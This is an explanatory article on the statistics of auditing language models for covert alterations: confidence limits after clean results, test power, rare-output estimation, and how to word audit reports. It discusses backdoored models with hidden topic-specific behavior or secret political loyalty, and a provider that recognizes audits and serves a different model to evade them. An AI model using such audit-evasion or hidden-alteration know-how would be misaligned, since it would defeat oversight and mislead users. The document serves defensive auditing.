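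The limit is not an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in further calculations as a precaution may backfire. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. For instance, averaging the thousand topic limits gives an overall limit of 10%, while pooling the same 30,000 clean answers gives a limit of 0.01%.

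With the actual base rate of 5%, the defender will see flagged answers from both models and can't use the rule of three. Suppose each model answers 3,000 random queries and the flagged rates come out equal. The 95% upper limit on the overall difference is then

1.645 × √(0.095/3,000) ≈ 0.93 percentage points

which is 46 times the true difference of 0.02 points. A hundred times as many queries would reduce this limit only tenfold, whereas the limit from the rule of three would shrink a hundredfold.

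### Certifying one model and comparing two

Kaur distinguishes certification, which puts an upper bound on one model's harm rate, from comparing the rates of two models. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 clean answers, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 answers per model. At rates ten times lower, certification takes 2,995 answers and the comparison takes about 37,000 per model.

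Certification takes fewer queries than the comparison because a model with a 1% harm rate should give about three harmful answers in 299, so finding none would be unlikely. The comparison has to distinguish about 37 harmful answers from about 18, and both counts vary by chance. However, with so few queries, a model is likely to pass certification only if its harm rate is far below the 1% limit. A model with a 0.5% harm rate would give 299 harmless answers only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a model would need a harm rate below about 0.075%.

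Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are large enough to certify a harm rate below 1%, but none has enough statistical power to compare two models. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench limits the harm rate to 0.57%, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result 59% of the time.

Two models can both have harm rates below 1% and still differ, so certifying the suspect model doesn't show whether somebody altered it. Comparing the two models' upper limits doesn't show this either. If the trusted model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 queries and the suspect model gives none in 300, their limits are 0.1% and 1% only because the defender sent them different numbers of queries.

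How much a clean result should change the defender's mind depends on how much more likely an unaltered model is to produce it than an altered one. In the running example with a base rate of zero, the altered model is 0.55 times as likely as an unaltered one to give 3,000 clean answers. A defender who started with even odds should still think there is a 35% chance that the model was altered.

The same reasoning applies when an expert or an automated agent searches for harmful behavior. Kaur counts a whole search as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier answers. Suppose a search succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful search divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the search instead succeeds on 85% of acceptable models, one unsuccessful search reduces the odds by only a third.

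An auditor has to try the same search on a model known to have the behavior and on one known not to. Lamerton and Roger did this for secret loyalty to a politician. Auditors who didn't know which politician found nothing in models with or without the loyalty, so a clean result from such an audit would be almost no evidence that the loyalty is absent.

### From test prompts to users

These limits apply only to prompts like the ones the defender sent. Kaur points out that they don't limit the rate among users unless the auditor assumes some link between the users' prompts and the defender's. Srivastava gives the example of a benchmark with hardly any toxic language and a group of users whose prompts are mostly toxic.

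Suppose the altered topic in the running example makes up 0.1% of test prompts but half of one group's queries, and the base rate is zero. The suspect model then gives that group a flagged answer 10% of the time. With Srivastava's bound, adjusted for the on-topic effect of 0.20, even the best estimate of that rate from 3,000 random test queries has a worst-case expected error of at least

(0.5 × 0.20/4) × (1 − 0.0002)^3,000 ≈ 1.4 percentage points

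A defender who reports a rate of zero after a clean result does worse. This model gives a clean result 55% of the time, and the report is then wrong by the full 10 points.

The defender can extend the limit to users in two ways, each with its own assumption:

- If no kind of prompt is more than r times as common among users as in the test, the rate among users is below 3r/n. With r = 10 and 3,000 clean queries, the limit is 1%. For the group above, r is 500 and the limit is 50%.
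- If the total variation distance between users' prompts and test prompts is at most τ, the rate among users is below 3/n + τ. With τ = 0.01 and 3,000 clean queries, the limit is 1.1%, and no number of test queries can bring it below 1%.

Neither assumption is safe for public benchmarks. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble actual attackers' prompts.

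Even a test whose prompts perfectly match users' prompts can miss a rare behavior, because a service answers far more queries than any test contains. Suppose a model shows a behavior once in 100,000 answers. A test with 3,000 queries misses it 97% of the time, but if the service answers a million queries a day, the behavior appears about ten times a day. The clean test is also compatible with a rate just under 0.1%, or almost 1,000 cases a day. Lowering that upper limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean queries, about as many as the service answers in seven hours.

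### Estimating rates below 1/n

Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of behaviors too rare to appear in a test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random inputs make a small model choose one particular token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. They tried two main approaches:

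- Importance sampling searches for inputs that favor the token, then gives each input less weight to make up for having favored it.
- Activation extrapolation splits the model's activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling. But they had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high.

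Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Its estimates were less biased but varied more, so activation extrapolation was still the better choice when underestimates were much worse than overestimates. Both studies used models with at most four layers and considered only a single output token.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They steered a model towards harmful answers, sampled from the steered version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the steered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Direct sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

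The method requires the model's weights, a reliable judge and a known behavior to steer towards. Each estimate also covers only one prompt. When Angell and colleagues reworded a question about spreading xenophobia, a Llama model's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts on the same topic.

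Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set:

1. For each test prompt, measure the probability that the model shows the behavior.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of how many prompts it takes, on average, to find one with a probability of at least p.
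4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the method predicts about 10^−2 among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 among 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

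Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. For a test of 3,000 queries, a deployment of a million queries is within that range, but a year at a million queries a day is about 120,000 times the size of the test. They also assumed that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution.

The forecast is accurate only if the line continues smoothly from common prompts to rare ones, and this is its main weakness for a narrow alteration. If the behavior has a sharp boundary and the test contains no on-topic prompt, the ten highest probabilities are the same for the altered and trusted models, so both models get the same forecast.

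### What more queries cannot rule out

A provider may serve a different model during the audit. Zhu and colleagues describe such a provider with the formula

answers received = (1 − q(x)) × trusted model + q(x) × altered model

where q(x) is the probability of sending prompt x to the altered model, and may depend on earlier queries. If the provider recognizes the audit and sets q(x) to zero, every answer comes from the trusted model. The audit then correctly finds no difference, but its result doesn't apply to what other users receive.

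Zhu and colleagues try to prevent switching by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic and sending each one only once. A stratified test with 140 questions on each of a thousand topics is easier to recognize, so the defender would need to spread the questions over many accounts and a longer period. Spreading them out makes switching harder but can't rule it out.

*Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching. It proposes a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, which would let the provider prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced the answer. The defender would still have to test that model for alterations. If the proof covered only the weights, the provider could still change the system prompt, as happened with Grok.

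More queries also can't compensate for a topic missing from the list. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody altered the model and an 80% chance that the list would include the altered topic. After a clean result from a test with 80% power on listed topics and a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of an alteration falls from 10% to about 4%. Even if the test could detect every alteration on the listed topics, the probability would still be about 2%, because the altered topic might not be on the list.

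### Wording a clean result

A report that the auditors "found no significant difference" leaves out the numbers needed to judge the result. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 answers, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which matters more to users.

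Kaur recommends that auditors state what they counted, how they chose the prompts, how many independent trials they ran and what size of difference they could have detected. For a clean stratified test in the running example, the wording might be:

The auditors sent the suspect model and the trusted model the same 140 prompts on each of 1,000 listed topics, drew one answer per prompt from each model, and used one judge with fixed instructions to flag the behavior named in the test plan. No topic showed a difference above the threshold, which they had set in advance to keep the false alarm rate for the whole test at or below 5%. If the suspect model had shown the behavior in 25% of answers on one listed topic, and the trusted model in 5%, the test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would almost certainly have missed a rise from 5% to 10%. The result applies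 to the listed topics, the named behavior, and the settings and dates in the appendix. It puts no upper limit on how often users encounter the behavior on other topics. The auditors could not verify that the provider serves its customers the same model that answered the test prompts.
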